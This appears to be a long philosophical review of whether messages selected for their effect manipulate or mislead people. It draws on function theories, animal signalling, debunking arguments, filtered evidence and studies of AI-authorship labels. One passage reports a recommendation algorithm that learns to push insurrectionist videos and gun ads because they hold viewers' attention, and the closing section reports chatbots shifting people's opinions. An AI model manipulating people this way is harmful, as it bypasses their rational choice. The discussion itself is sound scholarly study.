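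The reply also doesn't address every way the view could be too broad. Klenk admits that, on his view, generative AI systems might be necessarily manipulative. He says this would be unhelpful because it would blur what is plausibly a line between legitimate and illegitimate uses of these systems. In his summary of the view, he writes that avoiding an overly broad classification of such systems "remains a key challenge", and that revealing reasons should play a "decisive role" in the choice of means. That requirement might exempt some systems, but he doesn't say how to tell whether a role is decisive when the sender has mixed aims.

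A more recent critic, Graff (2025), would rather not rely on the concept of manipulation at all. In *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, he argues that the standard accounts, including Noggle's, require an intention or attitude that is hard to find in a social media company or its algorithms. Jessica Pepp and her co-authors avoid this problem by asking whether a behavior's tendency to influence people helps explain why it occurs. Graff thinks this is an improvement, but objects that nobody can explain many of the outputs of complex learning systems. He proposes instead that online influence is wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could have refrained. Autonomy here means the ability to act for good reasons that fit one's own commitments and plans.

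Graff's objection also applies to the indifference view, which likewise depends on explaining why a sender used certain means. But an investigator doesn't always need to understand how a system works internally to explain its output. In Graff's example, a fictional social network shows Alice her friends' party photos and then an advertisement for concert tickets. Perhaps nobody can trace how the network's algorithm arrived at that sequence, but everyone can know that the company trained it to maximize clicks and time on the site. In history B the output is even easier to explain, because the campaign has a list of 16 drafts and their scores.

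Switching to autonomy would also change the verdict on the leaflet. The leaflet gives voters accurate information about their own water, which should help them act for good reasons that fit their own plans. On Graff's view, it is hard to see what the campaign did wrong.

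## Can a message manipulate if nobody meant it to?

Several philosophers think so, because selection can give a message a purpose even if no person did. Klenk relies on this idea in his indifference view, where he accepts a function in place of an intention. The idea comes from philosophers of biology, who needed a way to explain what hearts are for without mentioning a designer.

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. In full, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z and Z results from X being there. Hearts, for example, pump blood and make a thumping noise. Animals have hearts because ancestors whose hearts pumped well left more descendants, so pumping is the function and the noise is a side effect. Philosophers call this kind of function etiological, from the Greek word for cause. Godfrey-Smith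 noted in *Functions* (1993) that much of the work since Wright's proposal has refined his idea.

Christopher Boorse raised a problem for Wright's formula in 1976. Gas leaks from a hose in a laboratory and knocks out the scientist before he can repair it. The leak is still there because it knocked him out, so Wright's formula makes knocking him out the leak's function, which is absurd. Justin Garson's more recent refinement avoids the problem by requiring competition. On his theory, a thing's function is whatever it did in the past that helped it multiply more or last longer than its rivals. The leak had no rivals, but the winning draft in history B had 15, so the draft can have a function whatever the staff intended.

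### Fireflies and false alarms

Biologists were soon describing animal signals in similar terms. In 1978 Richard Dawkins and John Krebs attacked the idea that animals communicate to share information. They called communication "a means by which one animal makes use of another animal's muscle power", a line that Martínez quotes in *Deception as cooperation*. On this view, selection favors signals because of what they make receivers do. Hurd describes the expected result as an arms race, in which signalers whose interests conflict with those of receivers evolve exaggerated, almost hypnotic displays, and receivers evolve "sales resistance". In a 1984 sequel, Krebs and Dawkins added that animals with shared interests should need only what they called conspiratorial whispers, quiet signals that take little energy to produce.

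Taken literally, the 1978 slogan would make honest alarm calls manipulative, since they also persist because they make other animals run. Deception is easier to define. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, start from the difference between deceiving and making a mistake. Low-ranking tufted capuchin monkeys sometimes give alarm calls when there is no predator, which distracts dominant monkeys from food. A capuchin can also call because it wrongly believes a predator is near. Both calls misinform the group, but only the first seems deceptive.

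With people, most philosophers would say the difference is an intention to mislead. Fireflies deceive without having intentions, so biologists usually say instead that the sender must gain and the receiver must lose. Artiga and Paternotte reject this too, because white lies can help the listener and some lies leave the liar worse off. On their definition, a behavior or feature is deceptive if its etiological function is to misinform and it does misinform. The mistaken alarm call doesn't meet the first condition, since capuchins have alarm calls only because such calls were right about predators often enough.

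The definition also covers Bill Clinton's denial of a sexual relationship with a White House intern. The denial's function comes from Clinton's intention rather than from natural selection. In this account, intention is only one of the ways a statement can acquire a function.

### Misleading people without knowing it

Krstić (2023), in *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception*, applies the idea to people. He calls someone deceitful if they intend to mislead, and deceptive if misleading is the function of what they do, whether or not they know it. His model is the female *Photuris* firefly. When a male of another genus flashes, she answers with the flash his own females would give, then eats him when he comes down to mate. She doesn't know what the flash means to him, but flashing brings her food.

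Krstić's best human case is belladonna. Women in Renaissance Venice used an extract of this poisonous plant to widen their pupils, because people thought wide pupils were beautiful. Recent research suggests a reason. People's pupils grow largest when they look at someone who arouses them, so a woman with wide pupils seems aroused. The women couldn't have known this, so they can't have intended to give that impression. If the explanation is right, belladonna worked by misleading people without anyone involved knowing it.

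Krstić's example of a television host is less convincing. The host wears makeup to look younger, and Krstić says the makeup's function is to cause false beliefs about his appearance and age. But viewers know television hosts wear makeup. They may just like how he looks, in which case the makeup would work just as well without misleading anyone.

Krstić also describes a job candidate who has lost faith in his research but follows the usual advice to present a calm, confident persona. One objection is that interviewers know an interview is a performance. Krstić replies that poker players know about bluffing and still fall for it. Another objection is that the candidate must realize he is misleading the interviewers, which would make him deceitful after all. Krstić answers that some candidates don't realize it. That may be true, but it is hard to confirm for any particular candidate. The example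 from Renaissance Venice doesn't have this problem, because the research on pupils didn't exist yet.

Following Garson, Krstić takes a thing's function to be the first step in the chain of effects that explains it. The heart's function is to beat, and blood circulation is a beneficial result. When a hog-nosed snake plays dead, the function is to mislead predators, and the result is that they go away.

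In history B, the campaign chose the winning draft of the pipe leaflet for the votes it would bring in. If the draft wins votes by telling people how much lead is in their water, then informing them is the first step and therefore its function. So the campaign may have selected an informative leaflet even though it never measured what its test readers learned. If the draft had won because of a catchy rhyme, its function would be different. The "careless" version of Klenk's view condemns the campaign in both cases, whereas the verdict under Krstić's approach depends on how the draft won.

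### Mud, a stranger and an algorithm

Deception requires a false belief or something like it, so a definition of deception can't show that a true leaflet manipulates anyone. In their 2022 paper *Manipulative Machines*, Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson propose that an influence is manipulation only if the behavior behind it occurs partly because such behavior tends to have that influence.

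This condition rules out accidents. Someone may mistake a patch of mud for a crack and act on that false belief. The mud hasn't manipulated her, because it isn't there as a result of fooling people.

*Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), Cardiff University's summary of the argument, gives a case involving a person. Daniel is three months sober and has recently left a relationship that revolved around drinking. At dinner with friends, he sees a stranger who looks very like his ex-partner and is suddenly desperate to get drunk. The stranger has changed what Daniel wants without giving him any reason to want it. But Daniel's reaction plays no part in why the stranger looks that way, so this isn't manipulation either.

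In the third case, an engineer at Instagram builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest users, as measured by how long they watch and how often they click. After training, it shows Americans of all political views far-right videos calling for insurrection, along with advertisements for guns. Some viewers sympathize, while others are appalled but can't look away. The engineer didn't expect anything like this. But the algorithm shows the videos partly because they keep people watching longer than they would rationally choose to, so the condition holds. Pepp and her co-authors conclude that the algorithm itself is the manipulator, and that companies have a duty to take precautions before releasing such systems.

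It matters which of a message's effects explain why it was selected. The algorithm learned from viewing times and clicks, not from gun sales, so the advertisements' tendency to sell guns played no part in why it showed them. If a viewer buys a gun, the purchase may therefore be closer to Daniel's craving than to the extra hour of videos, even though it is the more serious outcome.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient. The passenger who warns a driver of an obstacle also meets it, since he speaks up because warnings make drivers brake. Pepp and her co-authors also require that the behavior tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making. All four leaflets in the pipe example probably meet the first condition, since even the engineer presumably included the tap readings partly because she expected them to persuade people. The second condition depends on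 how a leaflet influences its readers, so it can't distinguish between identical leaflets. This account therefore treats a message's history as important but doesn't support the claim that identical leaflets can differ in whether they manipulate.

Pepp and her co-authors also argue that functions are easier to assess than intentions. This is plausible for a recommendation algorithm. As with Graff's social network, an investigator can know what the company trained the system to maximize. She can also change what some users see and check how that measure responds. She doesn't have to decide whether an algorithm can intend anything, or what a large team of engineers had in mind. The claim is less obvious for a speech that someone wrote last night. There may be no record of rejected drafts, and the easiest way to find out why the speechwriter chose those words is to ask.

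### What about the first message?

An account based on selection has trouble with a signal's misuse when it first appears. Artiga and Paternotte imagine a mutation that suddenly makes part of a population misuse an existing signal. They compare this to a collective error and don't count it as deception, because the misuse did not spread by misleading anyone.

Suppose a phone app's first notification frightens people into opening it, though its author was only trying to be brief. On the first day the fright is an accident. Once the company sees from its figures that the wording works and keeps it for that reason, the notification is there because it frightens people. Yet the first users read the same words and felt the same fright. A defender of the view can say that the notification was harmful before it was manipulative, but then the first users' complaint has to be about something other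 than manipulation. The change also has no sharp date. Artiga and Paternotte think a trait's function depends on what has recently kept it going, and they accept that there may be no principled way to decide how recent is recent enough.

A harder problem is that most messages are new, so selection has never acted on their exact words. *Deception as Mimicry* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2023) gives the example of a lie nobody has told before, "Bob moved from Bristol to Canberra to meet Cailin". Artiga and Paternotte say the lie copies what an honest person would have said, and that its function can come from the liar's intention. This works for liars, but not for an algorithm that has no intentions.

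Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* offers a better answer. She thinks a new item can derive its function from the device that produced it. Her standard example elsewhere is a chameleon sitting on something no chameleon has ever sat on. The pattern on its skin is new, but the mechanism that produced it exists because it hides chameleons. The new pattern therefore has the function of hiding this chameleon, even if the mechanism goes wrong and turns the animal a color that everyone can see. In the same way, a message could have the function of persuading people even if it persuades no one.

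When a function is derived, it matters what selection acted on. Capuchins have alarm calls because the calls warn other monkeys of predators. But if low-ranking monkeys habitually call near food when there is no predator, that habit may persist because it misinforms the others. The sound can be the same in both cases, so the function that makes the call deceptive has to belong to the habit.

In history B, selection acted on whole drafts. The winning draft may have succeeded because of its lead readings, or it may have succeeded because of a good headline, with the readings as a by-product, like the thumping of a heart as it pumps. To find out, the campaign would have to test drafts that differ in only one feature. In history C, selection acted only on the model's weights, so any function the leaflet has would be derived.

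### What if the signal helps the receiver?

Selection can also favor a misleading signal because the signal helps the animal it misleads. Birch (2019), in *Altruistic Deception*, gives the example of the pied babbler, a southern African bird. Adults make a purring call when they bring food to their chicks, and by 14 days old, the chicks connect the call with food. Soon after the young birds leave the nest, adults also purr in the minutes after an alarm call, when they have no food to give. The young birds come toward the adult and away from the predator.

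On Birch's definition, a signal is deceptive if it meets two conditions. The receiver must respond because the response helps in some other situation that the signal makes more probable from the receiver's standpoint, rather than because it helps in the actual one. Selection must also have preserved the sender's strategy partly because of what this response achieves. The purring call meets both conditions. Escaping the predator is good for the young birds, but they come because they have learned to expect food. Birch leaves open whether the call is biologically altruistic, since nobody has shown that it puts the caller at any disadvantage.

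His first condition is useful for thinking about true leaflets. Voters respond to lead readings because doing so helps them when their water contains lead, as it does in this town. If the campaign made its leaflet look like an official safety notice, the case would be different even if every sentence were true. People respond to official notices because officials usually send them, and the campaign would be exploiting that habit even though the voters need new pipes.

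Birch also objects that the functional definition of deception may count too much as deceptive. Artiga and Paternotte had left open what it means to misinform. One possible meaning comes from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who measures the information that a signal *m* carries about a state of the world *q* as

I(*m*, *q*) = log₂ [P(*q* | *m*) / P(*q*)].

Here P(*q*) is the probability of the state before the signal, and P(*q* | *m*) is its probability given the signal. For Skyrms, a signal misinforms if it raises the probability of a state that isn't the actual one, or lowers the probability of the actual one. Suppose a building has a single siren for fires and gas leaks. During a gas leak, the siren makes a fire more probable, so it misinforms people in Skyrms's sense, though the building has no better signal to give. In their later paper, Artiga and Paternotte reply that a deceptive signal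 must have the function of causing a false representation, which is different from hiding part of the truth. The siren leaves people unsure which emergency they are in, but it needn't make them believe they are in the wrong one.

Martínez thinks it is a mistake to judge a signal by itself at all. He uses a game of Skyrms's in which a sender sees which of three equally likely states the world is in, then sends a signal. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses one of three acts. The sender's payoff comes first in each cell:

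| State | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

In one stable arrangement, the sender uses the same signal for states 1 and 2 and a different signal for state 3. The receiver responds to the shared signal with act 3 and to the other with act 2. In state 1, the shared signal raises the probability of state 2 from one-third to one-half, giving about 0.58 bits of information in favor of the wrong state. The receiver also gets 8 instead of the 10 he would get with full information, and Skyrms calls this deception.

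But the receiver still averages about 8.7, compared with the 6.7 he would get by ignoring all signals and always choosing act 2, his best act without information. Martínez also describes a mirror-image arrangement in which the receiver always gets 10 and the sender averages only 4.7, because the receiver never chooses act 3. Martínez argues that if the sender is manipulating the receiver in the first arrangement, the receiver is manipulating the sender in the second. Even a code that is an exact compromise between the two can contain signals that are deceptive by Skyrms's definition.

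Martínez is criticizing accounts that define deception by the sender's benefit, which Artiga and Paternotte's account does not do. His point still matters for selection, because a signal may persist as part of a code that benefits both sender and receiver. For example, a water company might find that residents ignore mild warnings, and so send the same "boil your water" notice for serious and minor faults. After a minor fault, residents boil more water than they need to, and the company chose the wording because it has that effect. The residents may still be better off than if the company sent precise notices that nobody acted on.

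## Should you drop a belief on learning its message was selected for effect?

You don't automatically have to drop the belief, though it may deserve less confidence. Suppose a voter reads the pipe leaflet and decides that the town should replace its pipes. She then learns that history B is the true one: the campaign wrote 16 drafts and sent her the one that persuaded the most test readers. She may be annoyed with the campaign, but her confidence about the pipes should depend on how strongly her evidence now supports replacing them.

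New information can weaken a belief in two ways. Suppose a woman believes the water contains lead because a survey detected it. If she finds a second survey that detected no lead, she has a reason to think she was wrong, which philosophers call a rebutting defeater. If she learns instead that the first surveyors had a broken meter, she has no new reason to think the water is clean, but she can no longer base her belief on their readings. This is an undercutting defeater. She can still reasonably keep the belief if she has other grounds for it.

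A debunking argument is an attempt to undercut a belief by pointing to some fact about it, often its origin. An example is "You only believe that because a campaign tested 16 leaflets."

### When origins matter

The voter would commit the genetic fallacy if she decided that the pipes must be fine because a campaign had tested its leaflets. But a belief's origin sometimes does matter. Barker, in *Genealogical Defeat and Ontological Sparsity*, gives two cases in which you seem to remember eating a durian fruit for breakfast. In the first, a friend says she watched you eat it. In the second, she says she watched you take a drug that reliably produces vivid false memories of eating unusual fruit. Both times you learn what caused your memory, but only in the second case should you stop trusting it. Doing so isn't a fallacy unless you also conclude that you ate no durian.

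In *You just believe that because*, the philosopher Roger White (2010) doubts that a belief's causes matter as much as debunking arguments suggest. He starts with his belief that his friend Tom has a baby boy. He believes this because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen, which is usually a boy's name. The memory both causes his belief and gives him a reason for it. Many other causes of a belief are not reasons for it, but pointing one out doesn't show that the believer has no reasons.

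The voter could reply to the debunker that the test scores explain why she read this draft and not another, but that she believes the pipes need replacing because of the lead readings. If the readings are a good reason, the debunker still has to explain what the scores have to do with them.

In *An Explanationist Account of Genealogical Defeat* (2021), Daniel Korman and Dustin Locke try to say when such an explanation succeeds. In their main example, Nysha reads in a book that Namibia has monarch butterflies, then learns that the author had no direct or indirect contact with Namibia and was making things up. She should give up the belief, and a natural explanation is that the facts about Namibia had nothing to do with why she formed it.

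It would be too strict to require that the fact itself explain the belief. Tomorrow's sunrise doesn't explain anyone's present belief that the sun will rise tomorrow, yet the belief is reasonable. Korman and Locke settle on a condition about the facts that explain a person's belief and that she treats as reasons for it. If she isn't entitled to think that those facts support the belief, given everything else she ought to accept, then she has a defeater. Nysha's reason was that a nonfiction book mentioned the butterflies, but given what she now knows about the author, the mention gives her no reason for her belief.

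Another of their cases is closer to the campaign. Fred believes that someone has proved Fermat's Last Theorem, a famous claim about whole numbers, and so he believes the theorem. He later learns that his informant belonged to the Fermat Society, a group of Fermat's descendants who know nothing about mathematics and spread the story for profit. They picked Fred because he likes to impress people with mathematical trivia, and they always convince the people they target. Korman and Locke use this case against the rival idea that a belief is undermined when the believer could easily have been wrong. Fred should drop his belief even though he could not easily have been wrong. The theorem is a mathematical truth, so it couldn't have been false, and the society would have convinced him in any case.

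The society chose Fred for his susceptibility, just as the winning leaflet was chosen for its power over voters. But its members' ignorance of the matter, rather than their choice of him, undercuts his belief. If they had been mathematicians who had read the proof, he could have kept believing them, however carefully they had picked him.

On Korman and Locke's account, the voter needs to know where the campaign got its lead readings. If it copied them from an honest survey, they still support her belief, even though the campaign tested its drafts. If it would have printed any number that won votes, she is in much the same position as Nysha. She can't tell which is true just from knowing there were 16 drafts, though that might reasonably make her want to find out.

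### A test without causes

Bourget and Mendelovici (2023), in *Debunking Debunking*, think that accounts like this one are wrong to focus on what caused a belief. In their example, a random cosmic event gives a child the unshakable belief that ripe Gala apples are red. Later she sees plenty of ripe Gala apples, all of them red. She then learns that the cosmic event alone explains her belief. Bourget and Mendelovici think that what she has seen still justifies the belief, even though it didn't cause it.

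Their own test uses probabilities. Let *P* be the belief and *J* the justification for it. Learning something debunks *J* if and only if the person learns that it is not the case that

p(*J* | *P*) > p(*J* | not-*P*).

In words, she learns that *J* is no more likely if the belief is true than if it is false. For example, Carlos thinks Bob is a good student because Bob got an A in Alice's class, then hears that Alice gives everyone an A. Bob would have got an A even if he were a bad student, so the grade is no evidence that he is a good one. This is equivalent to saying that *J* is not evidence for *P* in the ordinary Bayesian sense, in which *J* supports *P* when learning *J* should raise the probability of *P*. Bourget and Mendelovici also think that justification comes in degrees, so learning about a message's history might weaken a reason without destroying it.

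How this applies to the voter depends on her justification, *J*. If *J* is "kitchen taps in this town gave high lead readings", learning about the drafts doesn't weaken it, since high readings are still more likely if the pipes are bad. If *J* is "I read the leaflet and found it convincing", learning about the drafts could severely weaken it, because a campaign that keeps writing drafts until one convinces people may end up with a convincing leaflet whether or not the pipes are bad. Most readers probably rely on some of each. They remember a figure or two and a general impression that the case was strong, and they should trust the impression less.

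The test also detects faults in a chain of reasoning whose individual steps look fine. In another of Bourget and Mendelovici's cases, Ariadne hears that Vera got an A+ from Fred, infers that Vera is a good student, and therefore expects a certain graduate program to admit her. Then she learns that Fred helps run admissions there and tends to block his best students. The A+ still shows that Vera is a good student, and being a good student still generally helps an applicant, but the A+ no longer supports the prediction. Something similar would happen if the campaign had sampled only houses with old lead plumbing of their own. High readings would show lead in those kitchens, and lead in kitchens is generally a sign of bad mains, but these readings would be little evidence about the mains.

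If the voter does lose all the support the leaflet gave her, she should go back to what she thought before she read it. Schoenfield, in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, shows this by treating a source of information as an instrument that reads either "*P*" or "not-*P*" and is right with probability *r* in both cases. If someone's earlier probability for *P* was *p*, then after the instrument reads "*P*" it should be

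*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)).

When *r* is 0.5, the instrument is no more accurate than a coin flip, so the formula leaves *p* unchanged. A voter who was 60% sure about the pipes before the leaflet arrived should return to 60%. Dropping to 50% would be a mistake, and starting to believe the pipes are fine would be a worse one.

### The clever arguer

Selection can mislead the voter even when every fact in the leaflet is true, because the sender decides which facts she sees.

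The best-known illustration is in *The Bottom Line* (2007), an essay by the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Two sealed boxes, A and B, are up for auction, and one contains a diamond. Some signs, such as a blue stamp, are more common on boxes with diamonds. A clever arguer offers his services to both owners, and the owner of box B pays more. The arguer writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a sheet of paper. Then he fills the space above with every sign that favors B and leaves out those that favor A.

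Yudkowsky argues that when an arguer works for the highest bidder, his conclusion is evidence only of who paid more. The bids fixed the conclusion before he looked at any of the signs, and nothing he then writes above it can change how likely it is to be right. If a curious inquirer first lists all the signs and then writes "85%" at the bottom, the conclusion depends on the signs, so it is useful to other people.

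This leaves the listener with a puzzle, because the blue stamp is real and does favor box B. A sequel, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, answers that she should consider both the stamp and the arguer's choice to mention it. Yudkowsky compares this to the Monty Hall problem, in which a game show contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a prize, and the host opens another door to reveal an empty room. The contestant's best choice depends on the host's rule for opening doors, even though she sees the same empty room in each case. If he always opens an empty room, she should switch to the remaining door. If he always opens door 2, whatever is behind it, switching makes no difference. If he opens a door only when she has already picked the door with the prize, she should stay with her choice.

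An example with numbers shows how large the difference can be. Suppose scientists have run ten independent tests of a claim. Each test comes out positive with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. A reader who starts at 50% sees three positive results. Her new odds are her old odds multiplied by

P(she sees this | claim true) / P(she sees this | claim false).

"She sees this" has to include how the results reached her:

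| How the results reached her | Odds multiplied by | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Someone picked three tests at random, and all were positive | 3.375 | 77% |
| The sender shows three positives whenever at least three exist | 1.19 | 54% |
| The sender shows every positive there is, and there are only three | 0.20 | 16% |

In the first row, each positive result is 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so the three together are 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.375 times as likely. In the second row, the reader learns only that at least three of the ten tests were positive. That has a probability of 0.988 if the claim is true and 0.833 if it is false. The ratio is about 1.19, so the three results, though genuine, raise her confidence in the claim by four percentage points.

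In the third row, the sender has shown every positive result he has. The other seven tests must have been negative, so the three positive results are a reason to doubt the claim.

### What a weak case reveals

The third row is an example of a lesson that the economist Bryan Caplan, on Econlib (2007), credits to his colleague Robin Hanson: an argument that is less convincing than expected should make people less confident in the claim it supports. Caplan complained that philosophers at a conference he attended seemed to think any valid argument from plausible premises strengthened the case for its conclusion.

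In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Tom Breton applied the idea to the clever arguer. If a man with every motive to make the best case for box B can point only to a few odd and inconclusive signs, the diamond is probably in box A. Breton thought listeners should therefore lower their estimate for box B on hearing that a clever arguer is about to speak, and raise it again as he makes his points. Another commenter objected that if lightning killed the arguer before his first point, the listener would have learned nothing and should still be at 50%. In Yudkowsky's version, the estimate climbs with each point and then drops suddenly when the arguer says "Therefore", because the listener now knows he has nothing to add.

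*Biased information as anti-information* models arguments as random draws from a bell curve whose middle we are trying to estimate. A draw below the current estimate should normally lower the estimate. If someone has been censoring the draws, the same draw can raise the estimate.

This reasoning assumes that the sender wants the audience to accept the message's conclusion. One commenter pointed out that an arguer who knows how his audience thinks could take money from the owner of box B to argue very badly for box A. A campaign against new pipes could likewise publish an idiotic leaflet in favor of them.

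A strong case from a clever arguer is also some evidence for his claim. dkl9 (2023) points out in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* that it is often hard to make a convincing argument for something false, so an arguer with ordinary resources will fail more often when he is wrong. The factor of 1.19 in the second row of the table is consistent with this, since it is small but greater than 1.

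The qualifier "ordinary resources" matters because the more drafts a sender can produce, and the better he is at writing them, the less his success depends on the truth. Hanson, in *Argument Selection Bias*, infers that among people who know one another, a reputation for being good at arguing should make a person less persuasive. He thinks audiences can't make this adjustment well once arguments have passed through many people, because they no longer know whose skill to allow for. The best arguers will then be especially tempted to join in.

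The voter still can't dismiss the leaflet just because its contents were selected for effect. Yudkowsky warns against using "that argument was filtered" to dismiss anything unwelcome. Someone who already knows a dispute well has usually heard her own side's best arguments, so a one-sided case from her opponents gives her no reason to assume there is more evidence in her favor. Warning people about filtering is most useful when they are hearing about an issue for the first time and from only one side.

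How much the voter should discount the leaflet in history B depends on how the drafts differed. If all 16 contained the same readings from the same random sample of taps, and differed only in headline and order, the testing didn't affect the data, and the readings are as strong evidence as they were in the engineer's leaflet. If each draft quoted different taps, the winner probably quoted the most alarming ones, and the voter's situation is close to the second row of the table. In history A, the engineer wrote down what had convinced her. If that was a few shocking readings, her readers should make the same allowance.

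### Seeing all ten results

Suppose the reader can look up all ten tests and finds that six were positive. Her odds go up by a factor of 1.5² = 2.25, so 50% becomes 69%. It no longer matters whether an honest friend or a clever arguer first showed her three of them. The full results screen off the history, which means that once she knows the results, the history tells her nothing more about the claim:

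P(claim | all ten results, history) = P(claim | all ten results).

An opponent can reveal what a message leaves out. In the town vote, a "no" campaign has a motive to publish whatever the "yes" campaign omitted. Yudkowsky notes that courts rely on this, and thinks that two clever arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when a question has only two possible answers. He is less hopeful about questions with many sides.

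A voter who checks every figure on the leaflet can rule out lying, but she still doesn't know what was left out. She is like a reader who confirms that the three tests were positive but doesn't know about the other seven. Even a reader who has seen all ten should ask who decided to run those ten, and whether there was an eleventh.

### Can the reader's own check be trusted?

People who hear an argument usually check it by thinking it through. If the argument is a formal proof and a computer has verified every step, its origin hardly matters. A commenter on *The Bottom Line* gave this as an example of a format that a clever arguer can't sabotage. But an argument that a town should buy new pipes depends on judgments about risk, cost and other uses for the money, and nobody checks those without error.

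Errors in the check are a particular problem when the sender chose the message for its ability to pass. When someone picks the option with the highest estimated value, it tends to be worse than it looks, because an option is more likely to be picked if its value was overestimated. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. If 16 drafts are equally good, and a reader's judgment of each is off by a random amount that follows a bell curve, her favorite will look about 1.8 standard deviations better than it is.

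The same thing happens with a check that an argument either passes or fails. Suppose a voter accepts 95% of sound arguments and 20% of unsound ones. To keep the numbers simple, suppose that every argument for a true claim is sound, every argument for a false claim is unsound, and her mistakes about different drafts are independent. The campaign has test readers who think exactly as she does, and it sends her a draft that passes if it can find one. She starts at 50%, reads the draft and accepts it:

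| Drafts the campaign tried | Chance that one passes if the claim is true | Chance that one passes if it is false | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 83% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 63% |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 51% |

Her check works well when there is only one draft, but it is almost worthless when there are 16. She is just as careful, but testing has removed the mistakes she would have noticed and kept any she wouldn't.

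This is too pessimistic because it assumes the drafts' mistakes are independent. If all 16 drafts rely on the same bad inference, a voter who can spot it will reject them all, and the extra drafts will help the campaign very little. Real drafts probably fall between these extremes. The campaign's test readers will also differ from the voter, so some of what fooled them won't fool her.

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), Scott Alexander defends readers who give up on judging arguments. If someone brings him a clever new theory of the Early Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes complete sense and then refuse to change his mind at all. He argues that this is correct when false arguments sound just as convincing to him as true ones, because an argument's being convincing is then no evidence that it is true. This is the case in the last row of the table, but it arises here because he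 knows too little ancient history, not because anyone tested the arguments.

This kind of self-doubt is harder to fit into probability theory than it looks. In an example that Schoenfield adapts, a pilot works out from her gauges that she has enough fuel to reach Los Angeles. Ground control then tells her that she has been short of oxygen, and that pilots in her state judge such evidence no better than chance. Many philosophers think she should return to 50% confidence that she has enough fuel, though White and others have argued against this kind of verdict. But before takeoff, she would have said that the state of her brain doesn't affect how much fuel a given set of gauge readings indicates. Under the usual rules, she should therefore apparently ignore ground control, which sounds like terrible advice.

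The tables avoid this difficulty by treating the reader's sense that an argument is right as evidence with a known error rate. Schoenfield doubts that this approach can work where people are truly uncertain about what it is rational to believe. But the voter can use it without settling that question. She only has to ask how often an argument like this one, produced in the same way, would have seemed right to her if it had been wrong.

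She can also check the claim against evidence the campaign had no chance to select. If she sends a sample from her own kitchen tap to a laboratory, the result has its ordinary error rate, however many drafts the campaign went through. Nobody chose her tap for its effect on her, though it may not represent the whole town's water.

### Was she manipulated?

Losing support for a belief and being manipulated can each happen without the other, which is inconvenient for a process-based account. When Carlos learns that Alice gives everyone an A, his belief about Bob loses its support, but Alice is a lenient grader and hasn't manipulated anybody. Suppose instead that the pipe campaign prints the full survey on the back of its leaflet, and the voter studies all of it. Her belief is then as well supported as it would have been if the engineer had written to her. On Klenk's "careless" version, the campaign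 would still count as manipulative because of how it chose the draft.

The defeater and any manipulation also occur at different times. The voter gets a defeater only when she learns about the 16 drafts, and until then her belief may be reasonable. If the campaign manipulated her, it did so when it sent the leaflet, whether or not she ever finds out about the drafts. Whether people actually become less confident when they learn how a message was selected is a question for experiments.

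Still, a reader who sees three positive results and mistakes them for a random sample will be 77% confident when she should be 54% confident. If the sender encouraged that mistake, he misled her with true statements, and she can object without any theory about why he chose his words. The smaller the gap between the two numbers, the weaker her objection. There may be no gap for a voter whose leaflet quoted an honest random sample and left out nothing that mattered, and a critic who still thinks the campaign wronged her will need another argument.

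## Do people discount messages when told how they were made?

People sometimes discount a message when told how it was made, depending on what they learn and when. Telling people that an AI wrote a message hardly changes how much it persuades them, but telling them in advance that a chatbot has instructions to change their minds can halve the chatbot's effect. Results are more mixed when people find out afterwards.

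A disclosure could change how much people trust the sender, whether they think the sender acted fairly, or what they believe about the claim. A voter who hears about the pipe campaign's 16 drafts might decide the campaign is sneaky and still want new pipes. Many studies measure only one of these outcomes. Others ask people how persuasive a message seemed, which doesn't show whether it persuaded them.

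### Labels that name the author

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a message supporting one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. An AI wrote every message, and the researchers corrected the factual errors. Some participants were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, some were told that a human policy expert did, and some saw no label.

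The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Support rose by almost the same amount with the AI label as with no label (a difference of 0.11 points). It rose by about one point less with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that could easily be chance. The labels also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was. However, the AI label could still have reduced the gain by nearly three points relative to the human label, which would be a sizable part of the effect.

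Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found a similar result in live conversation. In their study, 1,500 UK adults chatted with a persuasive AI about one of 60 policy issues. Opinions moved 12.6 points toward the chatbot's position without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent one. Almost everyone remembered the label, but it added little because at least 98% of every group knew they had been talking to a chatbot. That can't explain Gallegos's earlier result, because only 31% of the unlabeled group in that study thought an AI had written the message.

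Other studies have found that people discount messages they think came from an AI. A review, *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, describes an experiment in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Their belief in the theories fell further if they thought they were talking to a human. An older survey, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), reports that people rated arguments as less persuasive when the arguments were labeled as AI-written. It also covers a study in which people who learned that an AI had written some advice thought the source was less competent, but were just as willing to use the advice.

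Labels have a clearer effect on pictures. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in what the images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This difference makes sense, since an argument for a policy can be just as good whoever wrote it, but a photograph is evidence partly because a camera was there, so it loses most of its value if an AI made it.

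### Telling people that a message suits them

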